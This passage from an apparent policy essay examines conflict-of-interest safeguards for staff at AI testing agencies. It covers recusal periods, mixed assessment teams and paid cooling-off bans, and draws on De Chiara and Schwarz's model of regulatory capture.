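Staggering works only if recruits stay longer than the recusal period. If each left after two years, none of the four could ever assess A. If each stayed for three years, an average of 1.3 of the four could do so at any time. Those recruits will have left A at least two years earlier. They will still know how its managers react to bad news, but probably not how it trains its latest model.

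A mixed team could use the recent arrivals' knowledge sooner. Four specialists without ties to A could assess it, with one recent arrival from A as an adviser. Before anyone saw the results, the adviser would write down which tests to run and where A's own checks tended to be weak, then leave the grading to the others. This is looser than strict recusal, and the adviser could steer the team away from a known problem, but the written advice would at least leave a record to compare with any fault found later. When assessing B, the agency could limit A's former employees to two of the five team members, so that a competitor's alumni never formed a majority.

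All of this assumes that the four have sold their shares in A. If they had kept them, the conflict would outlast the two years and extend to A's competitors, so they might not be able to assess any of the three.

### The case against strict rules

Critics of strict rules argue that they select the wrong people. A long ban on industry jobs deters the experts companies most want to hire, but not people whom no company would hire. The agency, they say, ends up with independent staff who cannot follow the work. Some evidence supports this, since candidates for secondment to the US Energy Department turned down offers because of the restrictions on former officials.

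De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, accept part of the argument. They note that officials may take a lower salary because they expect a well-paid job later. An agency that closes off those jobs may therefore have to pay more, and industry loses the officials' expertise. They use a mathematical model to suggest a way to keep some of these benefits.

In the model, a company repeatedly asks to make a product that may be dangerous, and an expert at the agency looks for evidence of danger. Suppose the product is worth £10 million to the company, has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and would do £40 million of damage if it were. If the expert reports nothing, the state should approve the product, because the expected damage is only £4 million. An expert who finds evidence and hides it therefore does the company a favour worth £10 million, which the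 company can reward with a job. Because everyone can see whom the company hires, later experts can learn that it rewards silence even if no one makes a deal with them.

The state could pay experts a bonus for reporting evidence, but the bonus would have to compete with the salary the company could offer. It could also ban all experts from joining the company. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to ban only those who reported no evidence. Companies could then no longer reward silence with a job, and skilled people could still take one if they had exposed a danger.

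This would be hard to apply to AI testing. A tester who found nothing wrong with a safe AI model would face the ban, while one who exaggerated a fault would escape it. De Chiara and Schwarz's model rules out exaggeration by assuming that experts cannot fabricate evidence. They also warn that, if a company can affect how safe its product is, it may spend less on safety so that it can hire experts more often. An agency could reduce the first problem by judging a tester's work as a whole, including how well they had looked for faults, but it would need someone to make that judgement.

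The better reply to the critics is that the safeguards differ greatly in what applicants must give up. Recusal, mixed teams, published reasons and a ban on discussing future jobs during a case all leave a specialist free to return to industry. The offshore regulator roughly doubled its number of inspectors in the decade after it adopted its recusal rule. Higher pay and the oil downturn helped, so the rule may have hindered recruitment, but it did not prevent it. Some good specialists also do not plan to go back. The senior people known to have left AISI did not join frontier companies, and many of its staff had already given up far more money than a cooling-off period would cost them.

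Forced share sales and exit bans are the rules most likely to drive good people away, but an agency can soften an exit ban by paying staff while they wait. Six months' pay at AISI's maximum salary would be £72,500. If 20 of its technical staff left for AI companies every year and it paid each of them that amount, the cost would be about £1.5 million, or roughly 2 per cent of its budget. Agencies can also set different periods, and De Chiara and Schwarz think uniform periods across industries are unlikely to be best. What a departing tester knows about a competitor's unreleased model may be worth little after six months, whereas an inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for years. Personal contacts stay useful for as long in AI as elsewhere, so an agency could let testers start a company job after six months but bar them for two years from dealing with their former agency colleagues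 on the company's behalf.
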